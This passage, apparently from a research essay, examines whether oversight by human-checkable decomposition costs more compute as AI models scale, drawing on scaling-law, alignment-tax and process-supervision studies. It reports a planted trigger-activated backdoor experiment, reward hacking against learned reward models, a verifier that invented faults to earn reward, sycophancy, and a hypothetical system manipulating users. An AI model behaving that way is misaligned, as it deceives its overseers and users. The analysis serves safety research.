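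Gundlach and colleagues also analysed a case in which the ratio falls and then rises. Kaplan and colleagues and, later, Hoffmann and colleagues gave different advice on how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. If Hoffmann's advice is right, following Kaplan's wastes computation. In Gundlach's analysis, the ratio is about 2.6 for a budget of 10^16 operations, almost exactly 1 around 10^19, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. Someone who measured it only at the first two budgets would see the penalty disappear and miss the later rise. The penalty for human-structured decomposition could mislead in the same way if, as suggested in the previous section, it shrinks until models match people and then grows.

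Extrapolation is the weak point of the method. Gundlach and colleagues projected their results to 2023 budgets, about 100,000 times larger than those in their experiments, and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold over the LSTM. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, even though they held the curve to its measured value at 10^16 operations. For decomposition, the two exponents could be much closer together, in which case an error of the same absolute size might reverse the trend.

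The answer also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, have an advantage over LSTMs that grows by about 63% a year as budgets rise, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about a factor of two. T could likewise rise because end-to-end training improved, even if decomposition stayed the same. Tuning affects the comparison too. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap they found. Decomposed systems have also received less tuning than end-to-end ones.

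Tuning can also mislead in the other direction. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the ratio to measure the computation a model effectively wastes when its training text repeats, with values below 1 indicating waste. Some runs scored above 1. The paper attributes those scores to a flaw in the reference curve, which relied on a rule of thumb for the amount of text per parameter, rather than to a real saving. A T below 1 would warrant the same suspicion, since the end-to-end system might have been poor.

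The gain also varies with the type of material. *SMELT* (2026), a study of language models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, calculates the gain separately for 39 data sources at a budget of 10^21. When the sources are sorted by how well an ordinary model predicts them, the average gain is 18.0% in the best-predicted quarter, 13.8% in the third quarter and 15.9% in the hardest. A single T for all tasks would hide such differences, which are likely to be much larger for decomposition because some tasks divide easily and others hardly at all.

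### Finding a ceiling before reaching it

Most of these studies measured how well models predict text. Decomposition-based oversight has to compete with reinforcement learning, where the usual measure is the share of problems a model solves. That share can't exceed 100%, so a simple power law fits poorly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve:

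R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If a decomposed system has a lower A than an end-to-end system, T becomes infinite once the end-to-end system's success rate passes that lower ceiling. If only B or C_mid differs, T can be large but remains finite.

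In experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, Khatri and colleagues found that training methods differ in their ceilings, and that some methods that look better with little compute end up worse with a lot. They present this as a form of the bitter lesson. Many popular adjustments changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. That change has nothing to do with human knowledge or oversight, yet in a careless comparison, the lower ceiling could look like a limit on what people can supervise.

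Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 hours of a stable run, and it closely matched the results at 100,000. However, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling fits about as well as a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of computation and has no ceiling. Both account for more than 99% of the variation on average. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for the fit in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning.

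A short series of experiments can find an offset, and perhaps a slope, but it is weak evidence against a ceiling. According to Forethought, nobody has yet published a clean function from computation to compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning on written reasoning; the end-to-end side of the comparison is therefore poorly measured itself.

### A measurement of the burden of alignment

The closest thing to a measured trend in the cost of safety comes from Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. Canale defines the alignment burden as the effort that a particular method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target, and proposes that for each kind of risk it follows

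B = aN^α,

where N is the size of the model. (This *a* and α are separate from those of the end-to-end error curve.) There are three ways to measure the burden:

- the number of distinct failures that a fixed search for them finds, each of which needs correcting
- the amount of safety training, in examples or computation, that brings the failure rate down to the target
- the capability that the model loses on the way to the target, which researchers can express as the training computation it is worth.

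Canale then compares the burden with a budget that grows in proportion to N. Scaling helps if α is below 1, because safety then takes a shrinking share of the budget, but the share grows if α is above 1. With an exponent of 0.60, for example, a model ten times larger has ten times the budget but needs only about four times as much safety training.

Both of Canale's studies measured the computation spent on safety training. Canale preregistered them, fixing the analysis and the rules for reaching a verdict before looking at the results. In the first, Canale reused public data on Pythia text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. In the second, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to give fewer false answers, stop expressing risky dispositions such as a wish for power, and stop agreeing with whatever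 view the user states (sycophancy).

| What the training corrects | Exponent | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to adversarial inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

These results are encouraging but fragile. In the first study, the smallest models went through 60 rounds of training and the largest only five, which probably inflated the penalty for small models and lowered the exponent. In the second, larger models already gave fewer false answers, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead set each model the target of halving its own error rate, the exponent for false answers was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target on a comparable reading. The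 trend also steepened with model size. Curved fits put the local exponent for the 72-billion-parameter model at about 1 for dispositions and 1.15 for false answers, both with wide margins of error.

The Qwen2.5 models also show that a failure rate can be a poor guide to how much training is needed to fix it. Before any correction, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated view rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, but the number of examples needed to correct this did not rise to match. Canale planted a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 128 to 256 training examples removed it if they contained the trigger. When the examples lacked the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 of them in four of the five models.

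Canale also proves a result that explains why a trend might steepen. Suppose the total burden is a sum of several parts, each with its own exponent:

B(N) = a₁N^(α₁) + a₂N^(α₂) + …

The exponent observed at any one size is an average of α₁, α₂ and the rest, weighted by each part's share of the burden. As N grows, the parts with larger exponents take up more of the total, so the average rises. Its rate of increase equals the variance of the exponents under the same weights. A straight line fitted to small models on logarithmic axes will therefore underestimate the burden for large ones, unless all the exponents are equal.

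The effect can be large. If B = 100·N^0.3 + N^1.2, the observed exponent rises from 0.31 at N = 1, where the first part dominates, to 0.65 at N = 100 and 1.18 at N = 10,000. A researcher with only the smallest models would report that scaling helps a lot. The proof doesn't cover parts that level off or disappear as models grow, and these can bias the estimate the other way.

The same reasoning applies to the compute ratio under a similar assumption. A decomposed system's total computation is the sum of the computation its subtasks use. If each subtask's computation grows as its own power of C, then T also bends upward on logarithmic axes, and the fastest-growing subtask eventually accounts for most of the total. Early measurements would therefore understate the penalty at larger scales.

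Canale's exponents are not exponents of T, however. The studies measured safety training and involved no decomposition, and the amount of safety training doesn't show how much capability a model lost through it. The threshold of 1 also applies to a burden measured against a budget. T is already a ratio of two amounts of computation, so the threshold for its exponent, α/β − 1, is 0.

Canale's measure of lost capability would come closer. If a model trained with computation C loses capability worth B of that computation, it performs like an unaligned model trained with C − B, so the compute ratio is C/(C − B). This ratio would stay at about 1.11 if B remained 10% of C, and would grow without limit as B approached C. Canale proposes this measurement but has not made it, so T can't be determined from the published exponents, even for safety training.

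## What happened to built-in structure and to alignment training in earlier cases

Sutton's claim covers any knowledge that people build into a system, so cases outside oversight can test it. Several of these cases have measured scaling curves. Scale means the amount of training data or computation in the studies of network design, and model size in the later studies of alignment training.

### Convolution in image recognition

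A convolutional network slides the same small filters across an image, which builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested a model without most of this structure. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Before training, it has no information about which patches are neighbours.

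Convolutional networks were more accurate than transformers when trained on 1.3 million images, but less accurate when trained on 303 million. In a comparison of two networks that run at similar speeds, the transformer did much worse than the convolutional network with 9 million training images, but better with 90 million or more. Given ample data, transformers also needed only a quarter to a half of the computation to reach the same accuracy. Hybrids, which put a convolutional network in front of a transformer, did slightly better than transformers when trained with little computation, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

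The transformer had learned much of the missing structure by itself. Its internal codes for neighbouring patches became similar and came to reflect the image's rows and columns, and adding a hand-designed two-dimensional layout brought no improvement. A network with enough examples no longer needed people to supply the assumptions behind convolution, even though those assumptions were not false.

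Vision Transformers' early lead over convolutional networks was weaker evidence for the bitter lesson than it first seemed. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) tested a convolutional design as old as the Vision Transformer with a comparable computing budget. After up to 110,000 processor-core hours of training on about four billion images, the network reached 90.4% on ImageNet, the standard test. The transformers used for comparison had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% after an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 hours on the same type of processor. Many earlier papers had compared transformers with an older, weaker convolutional network, and the best transformers had also used far more computation. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already reported that a purely convolutional network could compete once it combined several existing design improvements.

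The match is approximate, because Smith and colleagues took the transformers' scores from other papers and their own network suits that processor especially well. Still, it removes most of the evidence that convolution carries a growing handicap. Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", since data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. That lesson differs from the one that threatens decomposition, because computation can matter most even when human structure does not increase the compute needed (a compute ratio T of about 1).

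### Symmetry in physics

Physical systems offer a cleaner test because some facts about them are exact. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if it always behaves this way, so that

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every rotation g. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained ordinary and equivariant transformers to predict how colliding solid objects move. At every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the equivariant transformer had roughly half the error of the ordinary one. The fitted error curves, where C is the budget, were 1.03·C^(−0.268) for the ordinary transformer and 0.14·C^(−0.236) for the equivariant one. By these fits, the ordinary transformer needs about 21 times the computation to match an equivariant one at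 a budget of 10^16, and about 12 times at 10^18. The uncertainty ranges of the exponents overlap, so the data fit a constant advantage as well as a shrinking one.

Two details weaken the result. When examples were scarce, an ordinary transformer trained on randomly rotated copies of the data matched the equivariant one, provided it trained for thousands of passes. The operation counts are also theoretical, and models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the equivariant model's advantage could disappear in practice.

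Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a stronger result in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. All four networks pass information between neighbouring atoms, but they differ in how much geometry is built in.

| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent for computation |
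|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Directions, as vectors | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate correctly | 0.403 |

If eSEN is the structured system and the unconstrained network is its rival, the formula for T from the previous section gives a ratio that shrinks about 4.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the rival's budget. This trend favours human structure, contrary to the bitter lesson. The ordering also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

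The four networks differ in more than symmetry, which makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. However, giving eSEN alone more detailed geometric quantities also improved its exponent. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the comparison leaves out ordinary transformers, the kind of general-purpose network that did best elsewhere, because they became unstable when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh scaled them up for this task. Every model also had to fit on a single graphics processor. Developers of prominent systems for predicting protein structure and molecular shape have chosen networks without this symmetry after finding no benefit from it.

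The way people imposed the structure also mattered. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left the network unconstrained and added a penalty during training whenever it got rotated copies wrong. The exponent for computation stayed the same, but each example took six times as much computation to process. They tested only one simple penalty, but the result suggests that a constraint may not have the same effect as a training signal as it does when built into the design.

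*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) supports part of Sutton's view. Model size, the amount of data and the training recipe could matter more than architecture for how well image networks learned symmetries. But every class of model respected the symmetries less well on new images than on its training data.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues measured a structural limit that did become a greater handicap with scale, that of LSTMs. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at any earlier word in its context window.

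This kind of difference may account for most of the progress in training efficiency. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small transformer, they found that most saved less than half the computation. The gains also overlapped, so together they made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying them. When the gains are projected to 2023 computing budgets, 88% of the total, measured logarithmically, comes from two changes whose value depends on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training text.

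*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had statistically analyzed published models and reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in exponents contributed almost nothing. Gundlach's controlled experiments isolate the cause better, but they used tiny models and relied on a long extrapolation.

Even if they are right, human structure may not be the cause. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. If computation had stayed scarce, they might have found different ones. Like the difference in tuning, this selection would favour end-to-end training over decomposition in a large-scale comparison.

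### Why some structure kept its value

Whether the built-in structure is true of the data explains much of the pattern. An exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so the best possible settings still lie inside the restricted collection D from the earlier inequality, and the restriction shortens the search without lowering the best score. An LSTM's fixed-size memory doesn't reflect how language works, and it can discard a word that matters later. Convolution falls between the two. It assumes that nearby pixels matter most to each other, which is usually true, and a deep enough convolutional network can still combine distant ones, so the assumption does little harm even where it is only roughly right.

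This explanation fits the cases in hindsight, and a built-in assumption can be true without giving an advantage. A large network may learn the same fact so easily that building it in doesn't help, as the Vision Transformer did with the layout of images.

Some decompositions are as exact as a symmetry. The rule for splitting permutation questions in the 2018 amplification experiment always gives the right answer. A formal proof is valid exactly when every step is valid, so checking the steps separately loses nothing. No such rule exists for a transit plan, because the value of each line depends on all the others. A supervisor who judges the lines separately may prefer a worse network, however much computation the system has.

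Physicists build in rotational symmetry because molecules have it, whereas supervisors choose small steps because people can check them, whether or not the problem divides at those points. Decomposition can also restrict a network's method of calculation, while even an exact symmetry leaves the network free to find its own. The symmetry results therefore refute the claim that human structure always loses its value with scale, but they support decomposition only where the pieces determine the whole.

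### Alignment training in 2021 and 2022

Alignment training is closer to oversight in purpose, and two early Anthropic papers are the main source for the belief that it reduces performance less as models grow. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very mild intervention on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They put a 4,600-word text before each question, with 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate.

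On two programming tests, the text made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, with no clear relation to model size, and the formatting of the test had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce performance.

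The following year, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tried a stronger method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compared pairs of responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was then trained to produce responses that the second model scored highly. Averaged over seven tests of language and knowledge, small models lost a great deal of ability. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when given only the question (zero-shot) and scored about the same as before when also given worked examples (few-shot). Bai and colleagues called the improvement an "alignment bonus" and warned that studying only small models could be misleading.

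Most of the bonus probably came from making existing ability easier to use. A model without alignment training may be able to answer a question but misinterpret the request. Worked examples make the request clear, and the bonus disappeared in tests that included them. Similarly, in programming, human feedback improved the larger models' code, but giving the original model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

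The trend may also be partly an artefact. The responses that people compared came mostly from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data suited large models better than small ones. The format of the multiple-choice questions also helped large models and hurt small ones. Even so, Canale's 2026 review of the evidence still listed only these two papers as showing an alignment tax that shrinks with size.

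### The safety cost in reasoning models

Later research has mostly studied how to reduce the tax rather than how it changes with model size. It has also moved to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a thousand examples of how to respond to harmful requests. One set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal.

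| Model | Average accuracy in mathematics and science | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal more than wiped out the benefit of reasoning training. This was a large model by the standards of 2022, so size alone had not stopped alignment training from reducing accuracy. Losing accuracy did not always make a model safer either. In another model, LIMO, SafeChain cut accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. But Huang and colleagues used only 32-billion-parameter models descended from the same model, so their results can't show how these effects change with size.

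Better methods have since removed most of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies available then still left a slight drop. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that two variants of a method lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning performance by 1.4 and 0.5 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model's by 0.4 and 0.3 points. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), models learn from safe responses they generated themselves. A 14-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points and a 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.2.

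Both pairs of results are consistent with a tax that shrinks with model size, but the evidence is very weak because each pair covers only two sizes and the differences are fractions of a point. The *ThinkSafe* comparison also does not hold safety constant. The larger model finished with a harmfulness score of 5.6, against 3.0 for the smaller one, and might have lost some ability if training had continued until its score was as low.

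Other researchers avoid a separate safety stage or restrict what it can change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's original training data, with a marginal effect on general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *SAVeR²* (2026) proposed combining carefully selected examples with rewards that a program can verify.

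*SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. This is a sensible way to detect damage, but measuring the competitiveness penalty requires a different baseline. If a supervised model stays level while a rival uses the same computation to improve, the supervised model has fallen behind, but its safety tax is zero under this definition.

### From tone to reasoning

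The 2021 and 2022 results are weak evidence about decomposition. The prompt mostly set a tone, and people gave feedback on whole responses, which is a form of outcome supervision. Neither method required a model to solve problems in steps that people could check, and a large model can learn to be polite without changing how it does mathematics.

The safety data for reasoning models are a closer comparison, because they include reasoning for the model to copy. The loss in performance seems to depend on how unfamiliar that reasoning is. Training on the short, fixed thoughts in DirectRefusal lowered scores by 31 points. SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a large DeepSeek model, lowered the main model's score on the science test by 7 points but a smaller DeepSeek model's by only 1. In *ThinkSafe*, training on self-generated responses lowered scores by less than half a point. Huang and colleagues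 also suspected that data close to a model's own reasoning do less damage.

These figures come from different models and tests, and the training reached different levels of safety. The training examples also dealt with harmful requests, so the losses in mathematics and science were side effects and don't measure how much performance a model loses by solving those problems in checkable steps. Still, the case for a shrinking penalty depends on checkable steps being close to the steps a model would take anyway, and the pattern fits that condition. If larger models' own steps move further from anything a person would write, imposing human steps could reduce performance more, even while the loss from safety training stays near zero.

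## Rewarding each step compared with rewarding the final answer

Process supervision puts human structure into the training signal rather than the network's design. The model can reason in any way it has learned, but it earns reward only for steps that a person, or a model standing in for a person, accepts. Most comparisons with outcome supervision use mathematics problems, because a computer can check the final answers and score both methods in the same way. Scale here means model size and training compute. Several of these studies varied something else, such as the number of labels, and the effect of adding labels may differ from the effect of increasing scale.

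### How a step-level reward model works

A reward model is trained to score another model's work. An outcome reward model is trained on complete solutions, each labeled right or wrong. A computer can usually assign these labels by comparing the final answer with the known one. A step-level reward model is trained on solutions in which someone has labeled the individual steps. After each step, it estimates the probability that the step is correct.

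To compare whole solutions, developers can multiply these probabilities. For a solution with n steps,

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Ten steps at 95% each give a score of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so the rule slightly favours short solutions. One very doubtful step is enough to give a low score to a solution that otherwise looks good.

Both kinds of reward model have two uses. In a search, the main model writes many solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score is the reward used to train the main model. Reinforcement learning is the harder test of a reward model, because training pushes the main model towards anything that scores well, including work that the reward model overrates.

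### School arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using a base model with 70 billion parameters. They measured final-answer errors and reasoning errors, which are the share of correctly answered problems whose solution still contains a wrong step. For example, one solution reached the correct conclusion that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

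The outcome-trained model saw five worked examples and then learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The process-trained model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. For each problem, the models wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Main model learned from | Method of choosing | Final-answer errors | Reasoning errors |
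|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training gave similar final-answer errors, and outcome training needed only one to four tokens of human input per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution. The models differed in their reasoning errors, although those figures are noisy. Raters checked 200 correctly answered problems per model, and the 19.8% figure drops to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

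The outcome reward model also learned to check steps without being trained to. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels for final-answer correctness, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used this model's score as the reward instead of a simple check of the final answer, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Among models first trained on human solutions, the final-answer error rate was 12.7% after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model and 12.9% with a step-level one.

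That is almost no penalty, but it was measured at a single scale and on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a special case, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. In other domains, a bad step can help a system get a good result, as when it manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### Harder problems and many more labels

Uesato's step-level model learned from only 1,560 marked solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They took their problems from MATH, a much harder set, and built both reward models from GPT-4. People marked each solution up to its first mistake.

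When the step-level model selected from 1,860 solutions to each problem, it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat the outcome model however many solutions they searched, and its lead widened as the number grew. More computation at inference therefore increased the advantage of step feedback, at least in a search. On the easiest problems, a longer search made the outcome model slightly worse, because it turned up more wrong solutions that the model scored highly. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-level model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

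In this comparison, the outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, and the people marking steps had concentrated on convincing wrong ones. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues ran another experiment on small models, whose original training had used about 200 times less computation. The large step-level model replaced the human markers, and all the small reward models learned from the same solutions. Step feedback outperformed outcome feedback at every quantity tested, from one to 200 solutions per problem.

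Some of that lead arose because checking only the final answer marks a solution as correct even if its reasoning is faulty. When the large model instead marked a solution as correct only if it accepted every step, outcome supervision improved noticeably but still did worse than process supervision.

The two model sizes don't show how the penalty changes with scale, because people supplied the step labels for the large model, a much stronger model supplied them for the small ones, and the training sets differed too. The experiments do show a trend with the number of labels. Lightman and colleagues use it to explain Uesato's near tie between step and outcome feedback: a little step feedback does about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback does better as the number of labels grows.

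They called their result a negative alignment tax. Davidson and colleagues used the same result to calculate their compute ratio of about one eighth. Training the reward model took about 0.001% of the compute used to train GPT-4, so nearly all the extra cost was human labour, which the ratio leaves out.

The result is weaker evidence for decomposition than that ratio suggests. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the main model by reinforcement learning, so they never compared step feedback with a fully end-to-end system. The step labels also depended on known answers, because the people marking steps could see the correct final answer and the researchers used it to pick out the wrong solutions most worth marking. Someone supervising a transit plan would have no known correct answer to use.

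### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stronger competitor, which arrived two years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on results. Fixed rules computed the reward by checking whether a mathematics answer matched the known one, whether code passed its tests, and whether the model marked where its reasoning began and ended. The reward did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%.

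Guo and colleagues suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, which is close to Sutton's argument. They had also tried step rewards early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons for giving up:

1. It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
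3. A model that scores steps leads to reward hacking, in which the main model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. Retraining the reward model to prevent this makes the whole process more complicated.

These reasons come from experience, not a controlled comparison, so they don't quantify the penalty. The earlier studies give some support to the second reason. Uesato and colleagues threw out about a fifth of their step labels because raters disagreed or problems were ambiguous, even though the problems were school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues accepted only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of trial questions.

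The third reason applies equally to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks. It preferred rewards that a rule can compute to rewards that a model has to estimate. In mathematics and programming, rules can check many final answers but can rarely check an informal step, so outcome supervision had the more reliable signal.

Reward hacking could still make the penalty grow. Guo and colleagues found that a reward estimated by a model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. In their last stage of training, they used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 training steps. If step feedback always has to come from an imperfect model, the penalty may be a limit on how much reinforcement learning is useful, while a system with a reliable answer check can keep improving. A better step-level model would raise that limit, but Guo and colleagues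 did not measure it.

### Does outcome feedback need more examples?

In theory, feedback on each step is more useful than feedback on the final answer because it identifies where a solution went wrong. With feedback on the final answer alone, learning which steps mattered in a long solution might take an enormous number of examples.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it need not. They start with a collection of solutions that have only a total reward each. They look for a rule that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the totals as closely as possible, then use the rule to fill in the missing step rewards. The error in the estimated value of a new strategy is at most roughly

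H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, |R| is the number of rules considered and δ is the accepted chance of failure. C measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes some step in some situation and how often the old one did. For a fixed C, the number of solutions needed grows with the cube of H instead of exponentially.

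The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Someone collected the solutions in advance. DeepSeek's model produced new ones throughout training, a case that Jia and colleagues leave open.
- The true reward rule is among those considered.
- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The old solutions cover the situations and steps that the new strategy will use.

Coverage is the hardest condition for language models to meet. If a new strategy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is 2^20, or about a million, times as likely to produce the whole sequence. When many routes lead to the same situations, as they can for a robot, C may stay close to 2. But a language model's situation is normally all the text so far, so the last situation already contains nearly the whole solution. C can then be about a million, and the formula guarantees very little. Jia and colleagues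 acknowledge that at the token level, their measure essentially becomes coverage of whole solutions.

The assumption about sums also rules out the errors that interested Uesato, because when two mistakes cancel out, the marks for the steps don't add up to the mark for the answer. The theorem is about the number of examples, so it doesn't predict how the compute ratio changes with scale.

Jia and colleagues also examine a popular way to label steps without people. Developers can have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer (*MM-PRM*, 2025). Suppose the chance of success was 60% before a step and 70% after it. Rewarding the step with the change, 0.1, leads to the same best strategy as rewarding the final result, but rewarding it with the new chance, 0.7, can lead to a worse one.

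These labels make step rewards much cheaper, but they are still based on final answers. A step that no person would accept gets a good label if it tends to lead to the right answer. Success with these labels is evidence that frequent feedback helps a model learn, but only weak evidence about the cost of human judgement.

### When no final answer can be checked

Guo and colleagues give writing as an example of a task that has no reliable signal for end-to-end training. For such tasks, DeepSeek trained on human-labelled examples and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

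Mathematical proofs are an intermediate case because many have no final number to check, but an expert can tell whether each step follows. Ten months after DeepSeek explained why it had dropped step rewards, other researchers at the company returned to judging the reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and failed to notice obvious flaws in them.

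Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians graded the proofs used as its first training data. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the faults, so they added a second model that checks whether the listed faults are real. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades.

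The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. The model's honesty in assessing its own proof determined 24% of that reward, so admitting a fault earned a higher reward than hiding it.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find, and Shao and colleagues automated the grading:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, further checks decide by majority whether the fault is real.
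3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade. If no reported fault survives, it gets full marks.
4. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human graders, and spot checks showed that its grades agreed well with expert opinion. With a large search, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

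This is still outcome supervision by Uesato's definition, since each proof gets a single grade. But the grade depends on whether the steps are valid, so correct reasoning is part of the outcome. Shao and colleagues did not train the same model on final answers alone for comparison or vary its size, so their scores don't measure the penalty.

Their method is relevant to the simplest argument for a growing penalty, that human judgement cannot keep up with computation. People wrote the marking rules and graded the first proofs, and then an automated verifier took over the judging. This took a lot of computation. For the hardest problems, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. If the verifier has a blind spot, all 64 analyses may miss the same fault, so repeated checks give less protection than their number suggests.

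*LeanPRM* (2026) describes a way to reduce that risk. It trains a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language, using labels for individual steps that come from Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. These labels cost less than an expert's and are more reliable than another model's. However, they come from the kind of problem where steps can be checked separately without losing anything, and there is no equivalent of Lean for policy or business decisions.

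### Approving a step before seeing its results

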